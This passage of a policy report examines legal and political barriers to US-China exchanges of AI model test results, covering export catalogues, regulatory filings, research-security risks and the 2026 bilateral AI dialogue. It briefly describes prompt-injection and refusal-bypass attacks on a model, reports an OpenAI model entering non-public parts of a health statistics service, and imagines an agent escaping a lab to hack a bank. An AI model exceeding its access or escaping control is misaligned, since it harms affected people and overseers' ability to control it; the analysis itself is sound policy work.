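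### Weaknesses in a model's safeguards

The 2021 rules do not define "vulnerability" and predate the public release of modern chatbots, so it is unclear whether they cover a prompt that makes GLM-5.2 ignore its safety training. A 2020 national standard on describing vulnerabilities defines them broadly, as exploitable defects or weak points that arise at any stage of a product's life. A prompt that reliably defeats the model's refusals fits that wording. But the standard also describes harm to the product's own security and normal operation, and a chatbot that explains how to make a toxin is otherwise working normally.

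Whether a weakness should be treated as a software flaw probably depends on what the attack achieves. If hidden text on a web page makes a GLM-5.2 agent send its user's passwords to a stranger, the weakness resembles an ordinary software flaw and the institute should treat it as one. The case for doing so is weaker when a prompt only produces forbidden text. A prompt that gets an agent to write malware and run it on someone else's network falls between the two, because it combines a failure of training with a conventional computer intrusion.

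If a bypass does count, the ban could last a long time for an open-weight model. Even if Z.ai repairs its own chatbot, it cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded, so a regulator might say that no full patch will ever exist. The cautious course for the institute is to tell the developer about the bypass and give CAISI only the success rate. It could also describe the attack in general terms, such as whether it used role-play or a foreign language, if a reader could not rebuild the prompt from that description.

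### The October 2026 draft export list

China also controls technology exports through a catalogue that its commerce and science ministries maintain. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the July 2025 version, one part of the catalogue lists technologies that may not leave China under any circumstances, and a much longer part lists technologies whose export is restricted.

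Separate regulations on technology trade require an exporter of restricted technology to obtain a letter of intent before holding substantive negotiations with the foreign party. The letter can take 30 working days, and the licence the exporter then needs for the contract can take another 15. Two institutes planning a joint test could therefore need permission before discussing the details of a restricted tool.

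On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry explained the proposal in answers to reporters carried by Xinhua, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The table lists the AI entries closest to evaluation work. Its details of models and agents come from 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*.

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
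|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on China's core data | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Large models trained on China's important data | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models with at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability | Restricted |
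| Agents above set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use | Restricted |

A model needs to meet only one of the three technical criteria. 荣 reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies because it ranks in the top ten. The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This would exempt DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of the Kimi and Qwen models, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. It would also exempt GLM-5.2's published weights, whatever the model's size.

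Releasing a restricted model's weights for the first time would still count as exporting technology. The ministry proposes to grant automatic licences for such releases, so a developer could go ahead almost as soon as it files the paperwork. It proposes the same treatment for joint research and development that uses foreign resources, and for work on international standards. A joint evaluation with CAISI might qualify as joint research, and a shared test protocol might qualify as standards work, but the ministry does not mention evaluations in its answers.

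The draft treats remote access leniently, much as US export law does. Foreigners could use a restricted model through an API, app or website without this counting as an export. Installing it on foreign servers would count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. If Z.ai wanted CAISI to test an unreleased successor to GLM-5.2, it could keep the weights on its own machines and give CAISI a login. Sending CAISI the weights could require a full licence.

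The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as another move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to competition with Washington. Both accounts can be true, since malware generators are dangerous whoever uses them and large models are also commercial assets. 荣 links the proposal to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the sale in April 2026.

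No final version of the catalogue is known to have appeared by early December 2026, but one duty is already in force. According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register the export on the commerce ministry's online platform, including exports already under way on 16 October. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The duty applies when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let control of it pass to a foreign owner, and in any other cases the ministry may specify.

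Registration seems to have been quick for large developers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed it by 22 October for open releases and overseas licensing. The news came from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The same account said AI companies could continue their commercial work as usual, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The account's operators had an obvious interest in reassuring foreign customers, and the registration of models by two well-known firms is weak evidence of how the ministry would treat a laboratory that wanted to send a hacking tool to a US agency.

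### Whether the draft covers testing techniques

None of the AI entries that the ministry and press accounts describe covers model evaluation. Sharing scores, grading rules and statistical methods does not transfer a listed technology, so a Chinese institute could explain to CAISI how it measures GLM-5.2's abilities without registering anything. Cyber tests are the main exception, because their tools can do things that the draft controls.

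Agent software that gets the best performance from GLM-5.2 on bug-finding tasks is a form of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, even if its purpose is to measure the model. If the institute licensed such software to CAISI without having published it, it would be wise to register first. Under the final catalogue, the institute would probably need a licence unless it had already made the software public. A 2020 revision of the catalogue already covered techniques for finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code, without reference to AI.

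A tool that makes a model write malware and keep changing it to avoid detection is harder to share, because the draft would prohibit exporting that technology, even under the automatic licences. The ministry justifies the ban by citing attacks on critical infrastructure and the risk that criminals or terrorists could obtain the tools. A safety institute shares those concerns, but the available descriptions of the entry mention no exception for defensive research.

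The thresholds for agents could also affect an ordinary test platform. One covers planning technology that can divide a job into at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in the division and at least 90% success on each subtask. That level is not extraordinarily high, since an agent that just met it would complete all 20 subtasks only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) if its failures were independent. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company that has 32 steps. A Chinese platform built for attacks of that length might need checking against this entry, although the score it produced would not need checking.

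Biology tests face a separate problem because the draft catalogue would prohibit exports of technology involving disease-causing microbes, according to the ministry's answers. China's export controls on dual-use items already cover some technology for listed pathogens. The final catalogue could ban the export of an answer key with unpublished instructions for growing a dangerous virus, whereas US law would allow CAISI to apply for a licence to export one.

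### Test results filed with the regulator

Chinese developers already give their government safety test results that foreign testers do not see. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers general-purpose chatbots. A Lawfare article describes registration as a condition of survival in the Chinese market. According to China Briefing, more than 700 generative AI models had been registered by the end of 2025.

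According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, one product may need both a generative AI filing for its generative part and a separate algorithm filing for conventional components such as search and ranking algorithms. The safety tests are in the generative AI filing. For that filing, the developer submits a self-assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords, its set of test questions and the terms of service. It sends these to the CAC's provincial office, and they then go to the national regulator, which can also test the model.

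China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a 2024 technical document, which a national standard has since replaced. The document listed 31 risks and required developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering them. A developer had to test its model on at least 1,000 of these questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

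CAISI would learn little from these results about whether GLM-5.2 can write exploits. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The tests measure what the model says to an ordinary user, so a model could pass them all and still be a capable hacking agent. The filings reveal more about refusals, but a score based on a Chinese list of forbidden topics is not comparable with a score on CAISI's test of malicious cyber requests.

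The rules on disclosing a filing depend on who holds the copy. Article 19 of the interim measures requires officials and outside bodies involved in the assessments to keep trade secrets, state secrets and personal information confidential. The CAC therefore cannot freely pass a developer's report to CAISI, much as the Trade Secrets Act limits what CAISI can pass to China. The CAC's own test results could also be work secrets, since it produces them while carrying out its official functions. The public mainly sees a list of approved services and the companies behind them.

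No known general rule stops a developer from publishing its own scores. Z.ai could release the refusal rate from its filing for GLM-5.2 if the figure revealed no state secret and no confidential information from the regulator. A developer would be unlikely to release the keyword list and question bank without asking the CAC, because they show in detail what the authorities want chatbots to avoid. An unreleased model may have no filing, since the interim measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

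## Risks to researchers who work with the other side

A researcher can lose a grant, a job or the freedom to travel over a collaboration that breaks no export or secrecy law. Suppose an American professor wants to write a paper on GLM-5.2's published scores with a colleague at BAAI, the Beijing institute on the Entity List. US export rules allow this because the scores are public. But if the National Science Foundation pays for her work, a policy it announced in July 2026 rules out the collaboration, according to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026). Her colleague may also need their employer's permission to fly to the United States and discuss the results.

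### The China Initiative

Much of the caution among American academics dates from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department launched it on 1 November 2018, according to Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022). In 2020 the department's national security chief told each of the 94 US attorneys' districts to bring cases, according to congressional testimony by Yang (2026), a civil-rights advocate who opposes the programme.

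Most of the academic cases concerned ties to China that a researcher had not reported to a funder or employer, rather than spying. Alabama Public Radio (2024) reported that about 90% of the more than 70 cases involved ethnic Chinese people, and that only about a quarter led to convictions, usually on much lesser charges. The other cases did not all end in acquittal, because some defendants were abroad and never stood trial.

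Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was one of the best-known defendants. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement on a tax return. They alleged that he had hidden Chinese affiliations when he applied for a Department of Energy grant. They also cited millions of dollars from a university in Shenzhen, but MIT's president replied that the money supported an agreement with MIT, not with Chen personally. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022, after Energy Department officials indicated that Chen had not been required to disclose the affiliations. Although MIT had paid for his defence, Chen said afterwards that he would "never be the same Gang Chen again", according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump’s Troubled ‘China Initiative’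 After Failures, Criticism* (2022).

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, had less support from his employer. A US law limits NASA's funding of joint work with China. In February 2020 prosecutors charged Hu with fraud and false statements, alleging that he had concealed a post at Beijing University of Technology to obtain NASA money. The university dismissed him, and he spent more than a year under house arrest. The jury at his trial in June 2021 could not agree on a verdict. That September the judge acquitted him on every count, finding no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university later reinstated him.

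The department ended the Initiative in February 2022 after its review concluded that the programme was "not the right approach", according to Skadden. Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats* (2022) reports that the decision followed defeats in high-profile cases. Matthew Olsen, then head of the national security division, promised closer supervision of China-related cases, including decisions on whether a civil case would be enough. He also told reporters that the department stood behind the prosecutions still under way (WFDD, 2022), so investigations continued after the Initiative ended.

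House Republicans have tried more than once to revive the China Initiative. In September 2024 the House passed a bill that one civil-rights lawyer told the American Institute of Physics would restore the Initiative "in all but name", but the Senate did not pass it. A year later the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a spending package and, in the accompanying report, directed the Justice Department to revive the programme's policies. Lawmakers removed that language in January 2026, according to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026). No formal revival is known to have followed.

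### What funders and Congress now expect

Applicants for US federal research money must disclose their foreign appointments and funding, and often support in kind, such as free laboratory space. A 2022 law also makes members of "malign" foreign talent recruitment programmes ineligible. If a Chinese institute offers an American professor an honorary title or free computing time to run GLM-5.2, she should ask her university whether to declare it. A funder may treat an omission as dishonest even if the work was harmless.

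A researcher can lose a job over such an omission without being charged. *Science* reported in 2023 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had raised concerns about 246 scientists, most of them over ties to China. Of these, 103 had lost their jobs, but only two had been prosecuted. In a case closer to evaluation work, Indiana University dismissed Xiaofeng Wang, a prominent computer security professor, in March 2025, on the same day the FBI searched his homes. His lawyer said at the time that he had not been charged.

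Funders also keep lists of foreign institutions, and the lists are getting longer. The Pentagon's "1286 list", named after a section of a 2018 defence law, covers institutions and talent programmes that it considers a risk to research. The list now includes some of China's most prominent universities, according to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). The Pentagon told 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, according to Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). In October 2026 the Pentagon reported that all 30 had cut ties with organisations of concern. More than 80 collaborations ended, according to *Moolenaar* (2026) by the Select Committee on the CCP, a House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party and is chaired by the Republican John Moolenaar.

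The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used to decide case by case whether its money could fund collaborations with organisations on US restricted-party lists. Its July 2026 notice bars the use of its money for collaborations with any such organisation or its employees. Unlike the export rules, this ban applies regardless of what information is shared, so it also covers work on published scores.

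Congressional reports also put researchers' reputations at risk. In *CCP on the Quad* (2024), the Select Committee on the CCP criticised partnerships between named American and Chinese universities, and Georgia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, moved to end theirs. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) counted about 1,400 papers that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese co-authors. The committee published more than 700 pages of NSF investigators' files in October 2026, according to its report *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). A researcher named in such a document may have no hearing at which to respond.

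Chinese researchers also face visa problems. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have links to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. The State Department does not publish a list of these organisations, so an applicant from a Chinese AI institute cannot easily tell whether the bar applies.

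### Bills on joint research

The table lists the main bills of 2025 and 2026. Its details come from McKenzie's *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (2025), NAICU's *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward* and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft* (2026). NAICU is an association of private universities, and the NDAA is the annual defence bill.

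| Bill | Main effect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE Research Act | No federal research awards for people with broadly defined ties to "hostile foreign entities" | Passed the House in 2025; left out of the final defence bill that December |
| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act | No federal research money for work with organisations on US restriction lists | Introduced in May 2026; proposed as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill; not law on 19 October |
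| DETERRENT Act | More reporting of foreign gifts to universities | Proposed as an amendment to the same bill; not known to be law |
| Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act | Treats companies based in "foreign adversary" countries as arms of their governments in espionage cases | Introduced in July 2026 |

The House passed its version of the 2027 defence bill in July 2026, and a vote on a compromise with the Senate was not expected until after the November elections, according to ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

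The SAFE Research Act would have gone furthest, counting the affiliations of a researcher's collaborators as well as the researcher's own (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, 2025). AIP reported that a researcher who ended a disqualifying tie would still have lost access to federal grants for five years, unless the tie ended within 90 days of the law's passage. University associations objected that the definitions were "enormously broad".

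The U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (SIRA Act, 2026) is narrower but would still affect evaluations directly. It defines collaboration to include co-authorship, sharing data and exchanging research results. A university team on a federal grant could not use the grant even to compare GLM-5.2 scores with BAAI. The bill also covers organisations on the Pentagon's 1260H list, so the same would apply to Alibaba, to which American testers can currently send ordinary unpublished methods. It extends to anyone "associated with" a listed organisation but does not define the phrase.

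An agency could waive the ban if the work served national security or was essential to a clear scientific, public health or security purpose that the researchers could not reasonably achieve otherwise. A joint test of dangerous capabilities might well qualify. Within 30 days the agency would have to give Congress the recipient's name and the reasons for the waiver, and some researchers would not want that publicity. The ban applies to people working under federal awards, which include contracts, so it would apply to a contractor that tests models for CAISI but apparently not to CAISI's own employees.

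Moolenaar argues that agencies need one consistent standard and that taxpayers should not fund work with organisations the government already considers a risk. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, warns that broad legislation could discourage harmless research and weaken American innovation, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in promoting this argument, but Khanna made the statement to *Science*.

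The espionage bill matters less for an approved exchange. Prosecutors can already charge an employee with stealing trade secrets for secretly giving a private test set to a Chinese company. For the more serious offence of economic espionage, they must show that the employee intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The bill would make that easier when the recipient was a private company such as Z.ai.

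### The security case

Some of the conduct that worries US officials is well documented. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for copying confidential files on Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with technology companies in China. In 2022 a court sentenced Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal American aviation technology. One of his methods was to invite engineers to give talks at a university in China, and many legitimate exchanges begin with the same kind of invitation.

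Undisclosed ties to China are a separate problem. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of false statements and tax offences after he hid his paid role at a Chinese university and his part in a talent programme. According to the Select Committee on the CCP, NSF's files describe undisclosed appointments and Chinese pay that in some cases continued for years and across several grants. The evidence for hidden military ties is more mixed. In 2020 prosecutors accused a former Boston University student of concealing her rank as a lieutenant in the Chinese army, but she was already in China and no court has tried the case. In 2021 they dropped charges against five other visiting researchers whom they had accused of hiding military links.

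These cases show why disclosure rules are needed. An employer cannot judge a conflict of interest it does not know about, and private test sets and agent software for cyber tests would be worth stealing. But the cases involve secret employment or copied files, so they are weak evidence against an exchange that both institutions have approved in writing. They also cannot show how common violations are, because the committee chose which files to release.

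When the Initiative ended, David Laufman, a former head of the Justice Department's counterintelligence section, told WFDD that China remained a relentless threat but that prosecutors could deal with it without giving their program an "inflammatory" name.

### What surveys and paper counts can show

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. About 72% of respondents did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them.

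The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, helped run the survey, and participation was voluntary, so worried scientists may be overrepresented. The answers date from the months around the end of the Initiative and the collapse of the case against Chen. They are good evidence that fear was widespread then, but not of how common it is among AI evaluators in 2026.

Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang (*PNAS*, 2024) studied the publications of more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had collaborators in China to those who had collaborators in other countries, before and after the NIH began its investigations in 2018. The first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially in measures that accounted for citations. The comparison removes changes that affected all international research equally, but it cannot fully separate the effect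 of the investigations from that of the pandemic, because China closed its borders for longer than most countries.

Aghion and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese researchers who had American co-authors before the China Initiative. After the Initiative began, the average quality of these researchers' papers fell relative to other Chinese researchers' papers, and they worked less with Americans. The strongest researchers were affected most. But the decline in joint work may have started before the Initiative. The share of Chinese papers with American co-authors peaked in 2017, a year before the launch, according to figures from *Nature* cited by Science and Technology Daily.

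American and Chinese AI researchers still publish together. *Wired* counted 141 papers with both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at the 2025 NeurIPS conference (2.7%), compared with 134 among 4,497 the year before (3.0%). These counts predate NSF's ban and the 2026 dispute over the conference's sanctions policy. They are also based on institution, so they exclude joint work by Chinese citizens employed at American universities.

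These studies provide little evidence about evaluation work in particular. Counts of joint papers omit institutes that compare scores privately and those that abandon plans to do so. Most NeurIPS papers are also unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The studies make it plausible that legal scrutiny discourages evaluators too, but nobody is known to have measured the effect.

American institutions may also lose the people best suited to run an exchange. Science and Technology Daily cites a finding by the think tank MacroPolo that 38% of researchers at leading American AI institutions had studied at Chinese universities, slightly more than had studied at American ones. Many of these researchers speak both languages and know both research communities, but they may be the least willing to volunteer if the fears reported in the 2023 survey persist.

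### Travel limits and security warnings in China

Chinese researchers have to consider restrictions on travel as well as disclosure. Some restrictions are in published law or officially confirmed, but the best-known reports about AI companies rely on unnamed sources.

| Restriction | Basis |
|---|---|
| The authorities may stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security | Published law on exit and entry |
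| A US Patent and Trademark Office employee could not leave China | Confirmed by the US State Department in July 2025 |
| A Wells Fargo banker could not leave China because of a criminal investigation | Confirmed by China's foreign ministry in July 2025 |
| Officials advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States | *Wall Street Journal*, early 2025; unnamed sources |
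| DeepSeek's parent company held some employees' passports | *The Information*, March 2025; unnamed sources |
| Two founders of the AI company Manus could not leave during a review of its sale to Meta | *Financial Times*, March 2026; unnamed sources |

According to the *Wall Street Journal*, officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about Chinese AI. They also feared that the United States might have an executive arrested to gain leverage, as they believed it had done in 2018, when Canada detained Huawei's finance chief at Washington's request. Officials told those who decided to go anyway to report their plans before leaving and brief the authorities on their return. The newspaper describes advice rather than a complete ban, and no published order confirms the newspaper's account.

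If the account is right, Chinese officials may hear about anything an American tester says to a visiting AI executive. The visitor would also have reason to stick to prepared material, which is enough for sharing scores and general methods but makes it hard to work out why two tests gave different results. It is unclear from the reports how many people the advice covers or whether it is still in force. Chinese researchers have continued to appear at international conferences.

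The case of the patent office employee is relevant to exchanges between testers because the office, like CAISI, belongs to the Department of Commerce. The *Washington Post* reported that the man, a Chinese American on a private visit, had not mentioned his government job in his visa application. People subject to an exit ban sometimes learn of it only at the airport. CAISI employees with family in China might reasonably worry about going there, even for a meeting that Beijing had approved.

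The Ministry of State Security also issues public warnings. In the summer of 2023 it opened an account on the social media platform WeChat and called on the whole of society to help catch spies. That August it publicised the cases of two Chinese citizens whom it accused of working for the CIA. It said American officials had befriended one while they were studying in Italy and the other while they were studying in Japan. The evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot test the accusations. But a researcher who reads them learns that friendly contact with American officials abroad can later look suspicious, and the Counter-Espionage Law's broad wording adds to that concern.

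### Reducing the personal risk

A researcher is safer if the institution, not the individual, is the party to the exchange. In Chen's case, prosecutors treated the money from the Shenzhen agreement as his, but MIT could show that the agreement was its own, and it paid for his lawyers. Since 2019, senior MIT staff have given proposed projects with China an extra review for security, economic and human rights risks. Such a review creates a record that the university knew about the work and accepted it.

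For a comparison of GLM-5.2 results, the American institution could sign a short agreement that names the Chinese partner, the people involved and the data each side will send. A lawyer should check the restriction lists and the terms of every grant that pays a participant, and give dated, written advice. If one professor's grant forbids the contact, she could leave the project, or the university could pay for it from other funds. Using other funds requires careful records of working hours and computer use, because the funder may later ask whether its money supported any of the work.

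Working in a group reduces the risk for researchers on both sides, because a delegation can agree its topics in advance and several people can confirm what was said. A Chinese participant would want written approval from their employer for both the trip and the material. An organisation such as CnAISDA could issue the invitation, so no single researcher appears to have sought the contact. Online meetings avoid visas and exit bans, but the rules on what participants may disclose still apply.

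Researchers whose work was approved can still face consequences if a funder later changes its policy or a committee later publishes a report. The United States added BAAI to the Entity List a year after BAAI's 2024 meeting on red lines for AI, and the statement from that meeting still names the Western scientists who attended.

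## Government talks and the political limits on them

A government agreement could remove some of these obstacles, because officials can license, declassify or approve material that a laboratory is not allowed to send on its own. The United States and China first held official talks on AI in 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold them regularly. By early December, neither government had published evidence that they had exchanged any testing practices.

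### From Geneva to New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and the talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a senior foreign ministry diplomat led the Chinese side. The White House said afterwards that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and that American officials had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. No second round is known to have followed under Biden, although he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

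The subject came up again at Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could attack software. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping such models away from criminals and terrorists. Bessent also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world", which sounds more like exporting American practice than an exchange.

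Two months later the governments had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). It quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who argued that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is succeeding and failing. Without them, she said, the United States would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This is a good argument for an American audience, but it would give a Chinese laboratory a reason to say little about its models' weaknesses.

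Officials next discussed AI on 20 September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also taking part, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Trade negotiators had taken over the subject from diplomats and security officials.

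### What the two governments agreed in September

Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table takes the fact sheet's wording from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The last row draws on EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

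| Point | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
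| Testing models before release | On the expected agenda, according to Bessent | Not in the public summary |

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese statements still use "artificial intelligence". Trump uses his term as a new name for AI in general, so the difference may not matter. It could affect the incident channel, however, if Washington took "SI incidents" to mean only those involving the most capable models. The American text might then exclude a serious break-in by a small open-weight model that the Chinese text would cover.

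Both texts promise only an exchange of views, so neither government has committed to sharing data or test results. Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a syndicated Reuters report, quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Best practices count as test methods in this report. Bessent did not mention scores, test questions or transcripts, and China has published no matching statement.

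### Whether the November round took place

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account contains nothing about a round of the dialogue, the incident channel or testing.

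On American television the next day, Bessent listed among the main achievements an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article does not mention any exchange of testing practices. On human control, Xinhua's account of the summit reports only a general remark by Xi, so the claim of a military agreement comes from the American side alone.

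BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader result. It also relayed Trump's comment that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The report is weak evidence of a new commitment because BigGo is a news aggregator and neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview supports the phrase "minimum guardrails".

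Whether the promised November round took place depends on what the governments meant by it. The Korea Times took the White House's "next exchange" to be the Shenzhen summit itself, in which case the leaders' conversation was the exchange. If the governments meant a separate meeting of officials, there is no known report of one, and according to EconoTimes they had announced no date for it by 17 November. Officials could have met privately, but Bessent had raised expectations about testing only nine days before the summit and would have had good reason to publicise a result. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

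### Trade officials and missing testers

Running the dialogue through the trade talks has some advantages. Bessent and He have met regularly since 2025 and report to leaders who can approve an agreement. The New York meeting led within days to a commitment to keep talking, whereas the Geneva meeting led to no known second round.

AI shares the agenda in government talks with tariffs, rare earths and farm exports. When Bessent and He spoke in July 2026, Bessent pressed China on rare earths and agricultural purchases, and He expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures, according to TTNews (2026). Either side can offer or withhold cooperation on AI as part of a wider bargain. The Trump administration had already held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List to avoid raising tensions.

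No public text gives CAISI a role or names a Chinese institution that would do the technical work. Ministers cannot settle details such as whether both sides ran the same version of GLM-5.2. Unless testers take part, an exchange of best practices would probably consist of general principles that both countries have already published.

The incident channel is just as undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes also reported that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence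 that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Neither government has published anything that would settle whether Washington should tell Beijing about such a case.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers. American officials could call quickly to explain that nobody had ordered it, but their Chinese counterparts would have to decide whether to believe them before seeing any evidence.

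Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). He argued that the channel requires only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable, not trust in advance. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures could help officials clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

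Such channels have failed in past crises. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks an alert system would be easy to achieve but questions whether the two governments would use it well. He also points out that the plan leaves out private companies. Developers will often learn of an incident first, so a channel between governments depends on companies telling their own governments promptly.

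### Global rules, chip controls and the science agreement

Trump's opposition to international rules limits what American negotiators can offer. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Later that day, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public position with Bessent's work on a formal channel.

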